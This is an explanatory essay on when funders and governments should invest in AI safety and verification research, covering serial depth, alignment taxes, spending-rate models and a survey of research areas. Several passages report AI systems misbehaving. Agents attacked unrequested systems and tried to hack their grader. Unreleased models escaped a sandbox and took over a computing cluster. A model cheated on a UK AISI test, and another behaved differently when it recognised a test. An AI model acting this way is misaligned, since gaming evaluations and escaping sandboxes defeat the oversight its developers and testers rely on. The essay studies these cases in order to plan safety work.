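# Competitive pressure and the timing of investment in AI safety and verification research

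## What are safety and verification research, and why does their timing matter?

AI safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, or shows how likely they are to cause it. Verification research produces ways to check claims about AI systems, including those that rival companies or foreign governments make about their own systems. Both can take years, and researchers seldom control when the AI systems that require this work will arrive. Funders therefore have to decide when to start without knowing when the results will be needed, usually while competitors face the same choice.

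### What counts as safety research

Some safety work is simple, such as removing dangerous material from a model's training data. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it planned to let anyone download and alter. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The model then scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the filtering, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtered model was still much better at hacking than the one before it.

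Safety work also includes testing a model before release. OpenAI tested its GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 and decided not to release it because it fell short on safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Such tests also need research, because nobody yet has a dependable way to test a system that can recognise a test. When the safety lab Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo did not count its good behaviour as reliable evidence.

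That case comes from Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They sort the field into four areas. Risk assessment measures what a system could do and how bad that would be. Development covers methods that developers apply before release, such as Moonshot's filter. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience prepares the rest of society for failures, for instance by patching vulnerable software faster.

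All of this work has to keep up with the capability frontier, which is the level of ability of the most advanced AI systems in existence at a given time, released or not. GPT-6.1 Astra counts because OpenAI can run it, whether or not customers can. Advancing the frontier takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. The compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. At that pace, a two-year safety project that begins with one generation of systems ends when training runs use sixteen times as much compute.

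### Three jobs called verification

A developer can test a system it controls, but testing only samples the system's behavior, so ten thousand harmless answers don't rule out a harmful answer to the next question. Casper and colleagues follow systems engineers in using "verification" to mean checking whether a system was built to its specification. Engineers use "validation" to mean checking whether the specification itself was good.

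Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by computer, that software or hardware meets a written specification. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input. But it guarantees only what the specification states, and nobody knows how to write "causes no serious harm" in mathematical form for a system that can converse about anything. The method suits well-defined parts better, such as the code that keeps a model cut off from the internet.

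The remaining task is checking someone else's conduct. In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, a talk on AI governance, Trager (2025) distinguishes "home" systems, which the verifier controls and can query at will, from "remote" systems, which someone else controls. Tests and proofs on one's own models fall under the home case. Verifying a remote system involves every technical difficulty of the home case, and the verifier also depends on signals from an operator who may have reasons to mislead.

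Compute verification means checking how another party uses its AI chips without having to trust that party. Chips are convenient to check because they are physical. Large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can count what is in them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) presents a design for the hardest case, in which rival states want to hold each other to a slowdown. Its equipment would fit into existing data centres.

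Trager gives a reason for people who care about safe AI to fund ways of monitoring rival developers. The argument starts from a trade-off between a system's security and its performance. If researchers find a way to make systems safer at every level of performance, competing developers can keep the added safety, or they can relax other precautions to improve performance. Each has reason to choose performance if it expects the others to. If they could check on one another, they might keep more of the gain as safety. Trager sketches these incentives but does not measure them.

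### Why money cannot always make up for a late start

Lead time is the time from starting work on a tool to having it ready for use, and it can be very uncertain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates of what it would take to build checks into AI hardware that states could use to verify each other's compliance. The estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

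Part of any lead time comes from serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Adding people or money does not reduce that number. In a hypothetical case, a monitoring tool takes three stages of a year each. A team builds a prototype, runs it on real systems to find out where it fails, and then rebuilds it to withstand people who try to defeat it. Each stage depends on the results of the one before. If the AI system that needs the tool will arrive in two years, a team that starts today will finish a year late, even with a larger budget.

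After twelve months, the funder sees the problem and doubles the budget for year two. A second team joins the first in stage two, but that stage still takes a year, and stage three cannot begin until it ends. The extra money may have improved the odds that stage two succeeds, but the tool is still a year late and takes four team-years of work instead of three. If the original team had started a year earlier, it would have finished on the day the system arrived, without the extra money.

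Other jobs of the same size can be split into parallel parts. For example, a system might need safety tests in 36 languages, and a team can write tests for 12 languages a year. One team would again need three years. After the first year, 24 languages remain, so the funder doubles the budget and two teams write tests for 12 languages each. The tests are ready on time and take the original three team-years, even though the funder noticed the problem late.

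In symbols, let *d* be the serial depth, *t* the time each step takes, *W* the total work in team-years and *n* the number of teams. The shortest possible lead time is then roughly

max(*d* × *t*, *W* / *n*).

Money raises *n*. Once *W*/*n* has dropped below *d* × *t*, hiring more teams changes nothing.

Real stages are less rigid than this, because better tools can shrink *t*. Jan Leike gives an example from OpenAI in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Training a language model to follow instructions took several sequential steps, including collecting example answers, collecting human comparisons between answers, and training on both. The whole sequence took about nine months for GPT-3. OpenAI could later do it within three months because it could reuse data and code from earlier work. But Leike expects this saving to run out at some point, when more capable models need different techniques.

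An unlimited supply of researchers would not remove the problem either. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. Trammell argues that AI systems doing AI research face the same constraint, because more compute lets them run more experiments in parallel, but some computations within each experiment still have to wait for earlier ones.

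Researchers disagree about how much AI safety work must be done in sequence. Nate Soares, in *A note about differential technological development*, imagines that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, and the other 100 form four lines of work that take 25 years each, however many people join. If the dangerous system is 26 years away, there is a year to spare. Anything that brings the system forward by two years means it arrives before the serial work is done, even if all the parallel work gets finished as a result. The numbers are made up, and a reader objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering is much easier to divide among people, as the speed of wartime technology suggests. In 2014, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing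 existential risk* had listed serial depth among several reasons for starting early, and Ord called it the one he was least certain of.

### The cost of waiting, and the race

A developer whose monitoring tool is a year late can delay its new system by a year or run it without the tool. Delaying is one form of safety tax, the extra time, money or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safe. Many authors call much the same thing an "alignment tax". OpenAI lost time when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Moonshot gave up performance, at least for customers who wanted a hacking model for legitimate security work.

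Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation the safer model needs to catch up. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unsafe version, the tax is 100%. Leike's admittedly rough guess for the financial cost is that making GPT-3 follow instructions cost 5–20% as much as GPT-3 itself. The tax can also be zero or negative, and the reference entry *Alignment Tax* notes that a developer then has no reason to deploy the unsafe version. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies a training method meant to keep the tax low, notes that developers are more likely to use a safety technique when it is easy to add and reduces capability only slightly.

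How large a performance tax a developer can bear depends on its competitors. Leike suspects that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch suppliers so easily. In a race, arriving first brings an advantage, so each party gains by going faster than the others. Economists have built formal models of such races. In one, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, large rewards for being first give firms a reason to cut corners. Governments can face the same pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safety measures seem a greater disadvantage to a country that believes others are doing without them.

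### Who gets the value of safety research

Even without a race, a developer that pays for safety research gets only part of the benefit. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. A stable climate is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI: the company that does safety work bears the costs while others share the benefits, so each company is tempted to wait for another to pay.

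Suppose a study costs $10 million and would save each of four developers $6 million in avoided accidents. The study is worth $24 million to the industry, but a developer that pays for it alone and publishes the result loses $4 million, while its three rivals gain $6 million each without paying. The $24 million also excludes any benefit to people outside the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of fake intimate images, where the victims bear much of the harm and the company whose system made the images bears little.

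Safety knowledge is only partly a public good, because its owner can keep it secret. The forum essay *On closed door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff that leading developers leave some of their safety research unpublished. It suggests that mundane reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most of this, and expresses much less confidence about how often commercial motives are responsible. Whatever the reason, rivals must then do without the unpublished techniques or rediscover them at their own expense.

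Some safety work also pays for itself. When OpenAI trained models to follow instructions, people on average preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers needed no subsidy to continue this work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides the AI model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The AI provider may spend too little because it is not paid for all the value its safety work creates.

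Competitive pressure probably hurts early research most. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and results that others can use, which are the usual reasons for funding science with public grants. A product team can justify a filter for next month's release much more easily than the first stage of a tool that will take three years to build and be copied by competitors.

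Competitors can share safety information. Casper and colleagues give the example of Boeing and Airbus, and expect AI developers to have similar common interests in risk thresholds and some verification methods. In August 2026, the Washington think tank IFP published a report that opened with a letter AI company employees had signed in July. The report recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Anyone who takes up such a proposal has to decide when to invest and in what, and judge whether competitors will invest too.

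## What are the arguments for investing early and for waiting?

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risk does the most good. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Ord named five factors. One favours waiting and four favour starting early, but three of those four apply mostly to preparing for research rather than doing it, so the case for early safety research is weaker than the count suggests.

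### Ord's five factors

The factor that favours waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that people see a distant problem less clearly than a close one. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that a different risk, or a different part of the same risk, mattered more, or that she was needed more in regulation than in research. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work without her. She could not have known any of this at the start, but she could have waited until these things were clearer. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

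Course setting means finding out whether an effort is heading the right way, and redirecting it if not. It does more good early because more of the effort still lies ahead. Suppose a field will spend $10 million a year for ten years, half of it on a problem that turns out not to matter. Discovering the mistake after one year saves $45 million, compared with $5 million after nine years.

Self-improvement is worth doing early for a similar reason. A researcher who learns statistics at 22 has longer to use it than one who learns at 50, and the sooner an organisation fixes its hiring process, the longer it benefits. Growth means using effort now to have more of it later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can add labour much faster. Ord thought an hour spent early on building a movement could well bring in a hundred hours of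 later work, until the movement had reached the people easiest to persuade. He added that a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or fall apart.

Serial depth is the only one of the five that directly favours starting the research itself early. The business examples Ord knew of lasted a couple of years at most. If safety research is similar, serial depth is a reason to start a few years before the dangerous system arrives, rather than a few decades.

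Ord turned the factors into a schedule using a survey of 174 AI experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the leading researchers among them said 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. He advised using the first decade mainly for course setting, self-improvement and growth, and later decades for research on specific risks. Building up money, advocates and political influence suited the early period because people could apply them to whatever problem turned out to matter. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was real, or that gave a young field some academic standing and helped it recruit people.

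The first decade ended in 2024, so by that schedule it is time for direct research. The expected date has hardly moved since 2014. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His milestone differs slightly from the survey's, but it was only 12 years away when he wrote, compared with 26 years for the survey's date of 2040 in 2014.

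Nearsightedness also affects some kinds of work more than others. A tool for reading the internals of one type of model loses its value if developers switch to another type, but an inspector can count chips regardless of what software they run.

### How fast should a funder spend?

The simplest case of Ord's growth factor is a funder with a fixed sum. The funder can leave the money in the bank to earn a return and buy more research later, unless the dangerous system arrives first.

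*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a small model of this trade-off. All donors act as one and decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, arrives at an unknown date. If the donors have paid for enough research by then, they spend their remaining money on other good things; otherwise, everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance how much research is enough.

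The best spending rate peaked at about 3% of capital a year with a median arrival date of 2050, which expert surveys suggested at the time. With a median 100 years away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. A median ten years away raised the best rate to just 5%.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, arrived at much higher rates. Their single funder pays for research and for influence over AI developers, and cares only about the chance that AGI turns out well. Both purchases lose value with time. Research loses about 3% a year, and influence halves every 2.8 years as developers rise and fall. With influence and most other refinements switched off, the model comes down to three relationships:

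- yearly change in capital = *r* × *M* − *x*
- yearly change in research = *x*^0.3
- chance of success if AGI arrives now = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l* × (*R* − *R*₀)))

*M* is the funder's capital, *r* the return on it, *x* the amount spent that year and *R* the research accumulated so far. The last line describes an S-shaped curve, in which early research hardly raises the chance of success, later research raises it a lot, and further research adds less and less. *R*₀ is the amount of research that gives a 50% chance of success, and *l* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. A computer searches for the spending path with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI.

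Much depends on the exponent of 0.3, which means that doubling one year's budget yields only 23% more research that year. Ignoring interest, a funder who spends $10 million a year for ten years gets about five times as much research as one who spends the whole $100 million in the tenth year. In the forum essay's model, money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a funder who saves until AGI is close loses nothing if they time the spending correctly. The forum essay also counts leftover money as valuable. An earlier draft did not, and its best spending rates were much higher, reaching the entire budget in some conditions.

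Cook and Corlouer considered nine cases, varying the median date of AGI and the difficulty of the problem. The chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 was 25% in the easy cases, 10% in the medium cases and 4% in the hard cases. The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should have spent each year, on average, between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
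|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year, and concluded that funders should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%.

The best spending schedule varies most when safety is hard. If AGI is close, the funder has little reason to save. If AGI is decades away, money spent this decade would buy research on the flat early part of the S-curve, so the funder does better to save and reach the steep part later. The benefit of choosing the best schedule also varies widely. It beat spending a constant 4% a year by 39% with medium difficulty and AGI around 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with AGI around 2050.

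Cook's inputs were rough, and Cook admits to having thought about some of them for no more than five minutes. The funder's starting capital of $4 billion was a share of about $32 billion that Cook attributed to donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. More than half of that $32 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, weeks after the paper appeared. The assumed growth rate of 20% a year also depended on his fortune. Excluding it, the movement's capital had grown by perhaps 6 or 7% a year since 2015.

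The conclusion holds up surprisingly well despite this. Cook and Corlouer had also tried a growth rate of 5%, which lowered the best spending rate but left it above what funders were spending. Later that November, Cook reran the model with nearly all the inputs uncertain and with returns that could turn negative, and found that the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year.

They think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research that other people pay for. If companies and universities produce plenty of it, one philanthropist's timing hardly matters. Neither model includes a true lead time. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who rushes at the last minute gets poor value but still gets the results within the year. Adding tools that have to be developed one step after another would move the best schedule earlier.

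Cook and Corlouer tested a warning period, in which the funder learns that AGI is six months away and can spend a tenth of its money in that time. The warning raised the funder's prospects by 36%. It also raised the best rate of spending before the warning, which surprised them. Part of the reason may be their assumption that last-minute research goes further when there is more earlier research to build on.

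All these dates and balances are now outdated. In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040. According to Ord, the average forecast there fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. For anyone who accepts that change, the relevant part of the table is the left-hand column, which has the highest rates.

### What would researchers have done with more time?

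Early money does little good if it pays for research on systems that nobody ends up building. Before OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on and worked on theory or on small systems that learned by trial and error. Today's leading models begin by learning to predict human text, which changes the safety problem. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, suggests that such models pick up a deep understanding of human values along the way, which an AI that had learned from scratch to win at StarCraft would lack. Cook and Corlouer guess that if AGI did not come until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on 2022's language models would still be useful.

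*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) applies this reasoning to the calls for a pause that began in 2023. Dario Amodei is not a neutral judge, because he runs Anthropic, which would have had to stop developing models. He thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or engage in significant deception, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

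He considers the models of 2026 excellent subjects for research, and now supports pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind partly because of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the software that graded their performance.

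Researchers had anticipated something like the second part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traces his safety work to 2016, when he and five co-authors published a list of practical safety problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Their example was a cleaning robot that switches off its vision so that it cannot see any mess. Early work identified the problem ten years ahead, but researchers had not solved it by the time the agents targeted their grader.

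Some early work did carry over to later systems. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two video clips looked better. OpenAI later used the same kind of comparison to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the method became a standard part of training language models. The simulated robot differed from a modern AI agent about as much as Amodei's bacteria differ from people. But this is a famous success, and few people write up the safety projects of 2017 that led nowhere. Nobody seems to have counted what share of the early research proved useful.

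Amodei's argument is weakest for tools that do not depend on how capable the models are. Research on compute verification needs chips and data centres, and both existed in 2023. The most optimistic estimate for building checks into AI hardware is two years, so a team that began in 2023 could have finished by now. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China, and acknowledges that verifying compliance would be hard.

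Verification can also require time to think, and later models can't make up for that time if it is missed. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce how many nuclear bombers they had. Eventually someone realised that each side could saw its bombers in half where the other side's spy planes would see it. Ord thinks people come up with ideas like that only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time.

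People also disagree about how much a year or two would achieve now. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI systems helping with the research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks a sufficient slowdown probably requires an international agreement. If the remaining work does take many years, it is harder to dismiss a year in 2023 as worthless, at least for the parts that researchers could have started without today's models.

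### Hurry first, pause later?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also expects the most productive safety research to come late. He asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if only the interests of people alive today count. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. It leaves out future generations, whose existence depends on what people choose now.

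On this view, delay does serious harm, because about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would end ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase average life expectancy even with a 97% risk of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

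Waiting becomes attractive once safety work can lower the risk. Let *p* be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and *s* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. People die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best delay, in years, is then

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

and if the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. In rough terms, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work would cut the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points, since about 2.5% of people die in a year of waiting.

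Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk that everyone dies. If safety work removes 30% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a best delay of 3.2 years, which lowers the risk to about 6%. If it removes 90% a year, the best delay is only 1.3 years because the work goes quickly, and the risk falls to about 1%. If it removes only 10% a year, the best delay is eight months because waiting achieves little, and the risk at launch is still 19%.

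Many readers will find that last result hard to accept, and it follows directly from the person-affecting premise. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the risk from superintelligence against the risk of other catastrophes, so ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting. The best delay depends instead on the background hazard rate, the chance per year of such a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. If that rate were 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the best delay would rise from eight months to 29 years in the case where safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but notes that a 2003 paper of his showed that even very long delays could be right from their point of view.

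Bostrom's practical advice comes from a second version of the model, in which the rate of safety progress changes over time. Before AGI exists, progress is moderate because researchers have only its precursors to work with. Once they have the real system, they can probe it and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes that this brings very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In some cases it is even better to hurry through the period before AGI so that the rapid progress starts sooner.

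The burst of progress is plausible, but Bostrom has no measurements to support his view of its size or length. It also depends on what researchers have ready when it begins. A tool that takes three years to develop cannot help during a productive period of a few months unless someone started it years earlier, so a late pause would be more useful if the world had invested early. If Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from today's models, progress before AGI need not be so moderate, and there is less to gain from hurrying toward AGI.

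A pause also has to come at the right time and last. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is a few months ahead, which limits how long it could pause alone. He warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. For reasons like these, he says the model does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Planning without a date

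In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises against trying to pick a date. He gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years after March 2026. With a range that wide, a minister may simply choose the date that suits existing policy. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because by then there will probably be time only for crude responses.

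If a project's lead time is known, the forecast can be used to discount its expected value. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once held back from writing another book because he thought time was too short, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

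The discount is larger for people who expect AI sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 28% chance of transformative AI before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029, and a further 35% for the term after it. If that 35% is spread evenly over the four years and a verification tool takes three years to develop, a team that starts in early 2027 has about a 63% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, and a team that starts a year later has about a 54% chance. Waiting would be worthwhile only if an extra year of knowledge made the tool at least 16% more useful. That may well be true of research on a type of model that changes every few months, but it seems less likely for a device that monitors data centres.

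Both forecasts predate the summer of 2026. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since then, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Shorter forecasts make slow projects less valuable, but they also mean that each year of delay does more harm to projects that could still succeed.

Ord recommends that governments and academics put more effort into the possibility that AI arrives early than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared in that case. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone too far in this direction. Founding a research field or training students takes years to have an effect, but the effect can be very large. For example, when Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses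 that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best option about half the time once they allow for the chance that AI arrives first.

The choice between investing early and waiting depends on how much the same effort would achieve in each scenario, as well as on how likely each scenario is. Forethought calls this leverage, and compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one, which complicates the common assumption that the earliest date offers the most leverage because the risk is highest and the fewest people are working on it. Two researchers at Forethought separately estimated that this future would be about 30% and 50% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because they think a very early and fast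 transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. On those estimates, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk of takeover by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as work aimed at 2035 to be equally worthwhile.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well clear that bar. Funders would find it harder to put tens of billions of dollars to good use before the end of 2027, so Forethought suggests they aim at dates closer to 2035. The estimates behind this advice are very uncertain. One researcher put the chance that people with good enough values would end up with power in the 2027 scenario at 57%, and the other put it at 16%. The researchers add that 2027 might have come out ahead if they had made the estimates on a different day.

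A funder planning for 2035 still has reasons to spend now. New organisations and the researchers they hire need years before they can use large grants well. Forethought says that putting off all such work has drawbacks. If Cook and Corlouer's exponent is even roughly right, spreading a budget over the eight years from 2027 to 2035 would buy more than four times as much research as spending it all in the final year.

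## Which safety research has to start early, and which can be left to later AI systems?

Research has to start early if it takes many steps and does not depend on AI systems that nobody has built yet, and it can wait if it takes few steps and needs those systems. Most safety research falls between these cases, and published lists of priorities give only limited help with timing. For its *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate research areas from a list of 105 on importance and tractability, but an area could score highly on both and still be better left for later.

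*AI Forge* is a research agenda for university teams, from a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Eight leading AI companies took part in the workshop behind it. The agenda has 15 challenges in interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping it within limits) and robustness against deliberate attack. DARPA argues that companies underfund these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA's interest in military use affects its choice of problems. In one challenge, it takes the position that models should keep learning in the field because the operational benefits outweigh the risks.

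Kraprayoon's (2025) memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, prioritizes the science of testing AI, the security of AI hardware and model weights, and preparation for a world with many AI agents. Casper and colleagues' Singapore Consensus also covers societal resilience, which is not a priority in either American agenda.

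The last two columns of this table are rough judgements, since none of these agendas estimates lead times for each area.

| Area | What it produces | State in 2026 | Needs the newest models? | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft | US guidelines not yet agreed | No | High |
| Formal verification | Proofs about the systems around a model | Early, for AI infrastructure | No | Medium |
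| Resilience of society | Patched software, defences against disease | Uneven | Only to identify threats | High, mostly in the rollout |
| Alignment training | Models that try to do what people intend | In wide use, no guarantees | Yes | Medium, repeated for new models |
| Evaluation science | Tests that predict real behaviour | Poor predictions | For the tests, less for the methods | Medium |
| Interpretability | Explanations of a model's behaviour | Does not scale | Partly | High |
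| Oversight of stronger systems | Supervision of models that outperform their supervisors | Promising on small models | Partly | High |

### Work that does not need the newest models

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Defences include strict limits on who can access the weights and chips that keep data encrypted while processing it. Kraprayoon thinks protection against attacks by foreign states will probably take several years of research, and that companies may fail to coordinate on it without a clear signal of demand. More than a year later, IFP was still recommending that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

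Much of this work has to happen in order. Agencies need to settle the guidelines before engineers can build a prototype that meets them, and data centre operators will want to see it withstand attacks before they rebuild anything. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. If they are right, a three-year security project that begins in 2027 will finish too late for the first models that automated research produces.

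The model can also be the attacker. IFP reports that before the attack that helped change Amodei's mind about pacing, OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software safely) and took over one of the company's computing clusters. Security engineers can start work without next year's model, but they have to plan for an attacker more capable than any they can test against today.

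Sandboxes are a natural use for formal verification. DARPA wants to move from sandboxes that follow best practice to ones with proven limits on what an agent can do. Approving every action before it happens could cause long delays, so DARPA suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and checking the rest afterwards or by sampling.

The field is still working out its plans. The goals listed in Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026), the notes for a US workshop in August 2026, include identifying challenges and assigning clear ownership of the work. A modern AI agent can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so the organisers hope that formal methods can set guaranteed boundaries on behaviour that nobody can predict exactly.

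Later AI systems could write many of the proofs. A proof checker applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof, so people can use an AI's proof without trusting the AI. People still have to write the specification, and engineers can start now because the operating systems and access controls that surround a model already exist.

Resilience takes time because defenses have to be deployed after they are developed. A software company may fix a flaw in a day, but thousands of hospitals and water utilities then have to install the fix. IFP worries about areas where attackers gain from a new AI capability before defenders can develop or deploy a response. It cites biology as a possible example, because research shows that current models can design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions. Faster AI progress would leave defenders even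 less time.

New models help defenders see which threats are most urgent, but much of the preparation is useful whatever the models can do. Better disease surveillance, for example, would also help in a natural pandemic. One of IFP's tests for early policy is that it should bring benefits even if the feared AI risks never appear, and much resilience work easily meets that standard.

### Work that new models keep changing

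Alignment training tries to make a model do what people intend. According to DARPA, it can fail because the training objective doesn't capture what the designers wanted, or because the model learns behaviour that works in training but fails in a new situation. Every leading developer trains its models for alignment, but none can guarantee the result. Leike expects more capable models to need new techniques. Researchers can start on general problems now, such as getting a model to recognise when a task is beyond its ability and ask for help, but they will have to retest their solutions on later models.

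Evaluation science has a similar difficulty, because a test can become useless soon after researchers finish it. DARPA says that results from today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how agents perform in real use, partly because capable agents can learn that they are being tested. Agents can also cheat, as the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found when it gave a model a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to reach the institute's own testing systems and set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

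UK AISI built an automated monitor to look for cheating and checked it against examples people had identified. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats its counts as minimums. This kind of work can be reused for later models even when the test questions have to be replaced. DARPA wants tests that change as models improve, and test environments that researchers can disrupt partway through to see how an agent reacts.

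Interpretability is harder to schedule. Many current methods show only that a feature inside a model correlates with a behaviour. Suppose a pattern of internal activity appears whenever a model gives a false answer. The pattern might cause the false answers or be a side effect of them. To find out, researchers have to alter the pattern and see what happens. DARPA wants methods that establish causes well enough to predict what a model will do under stress.

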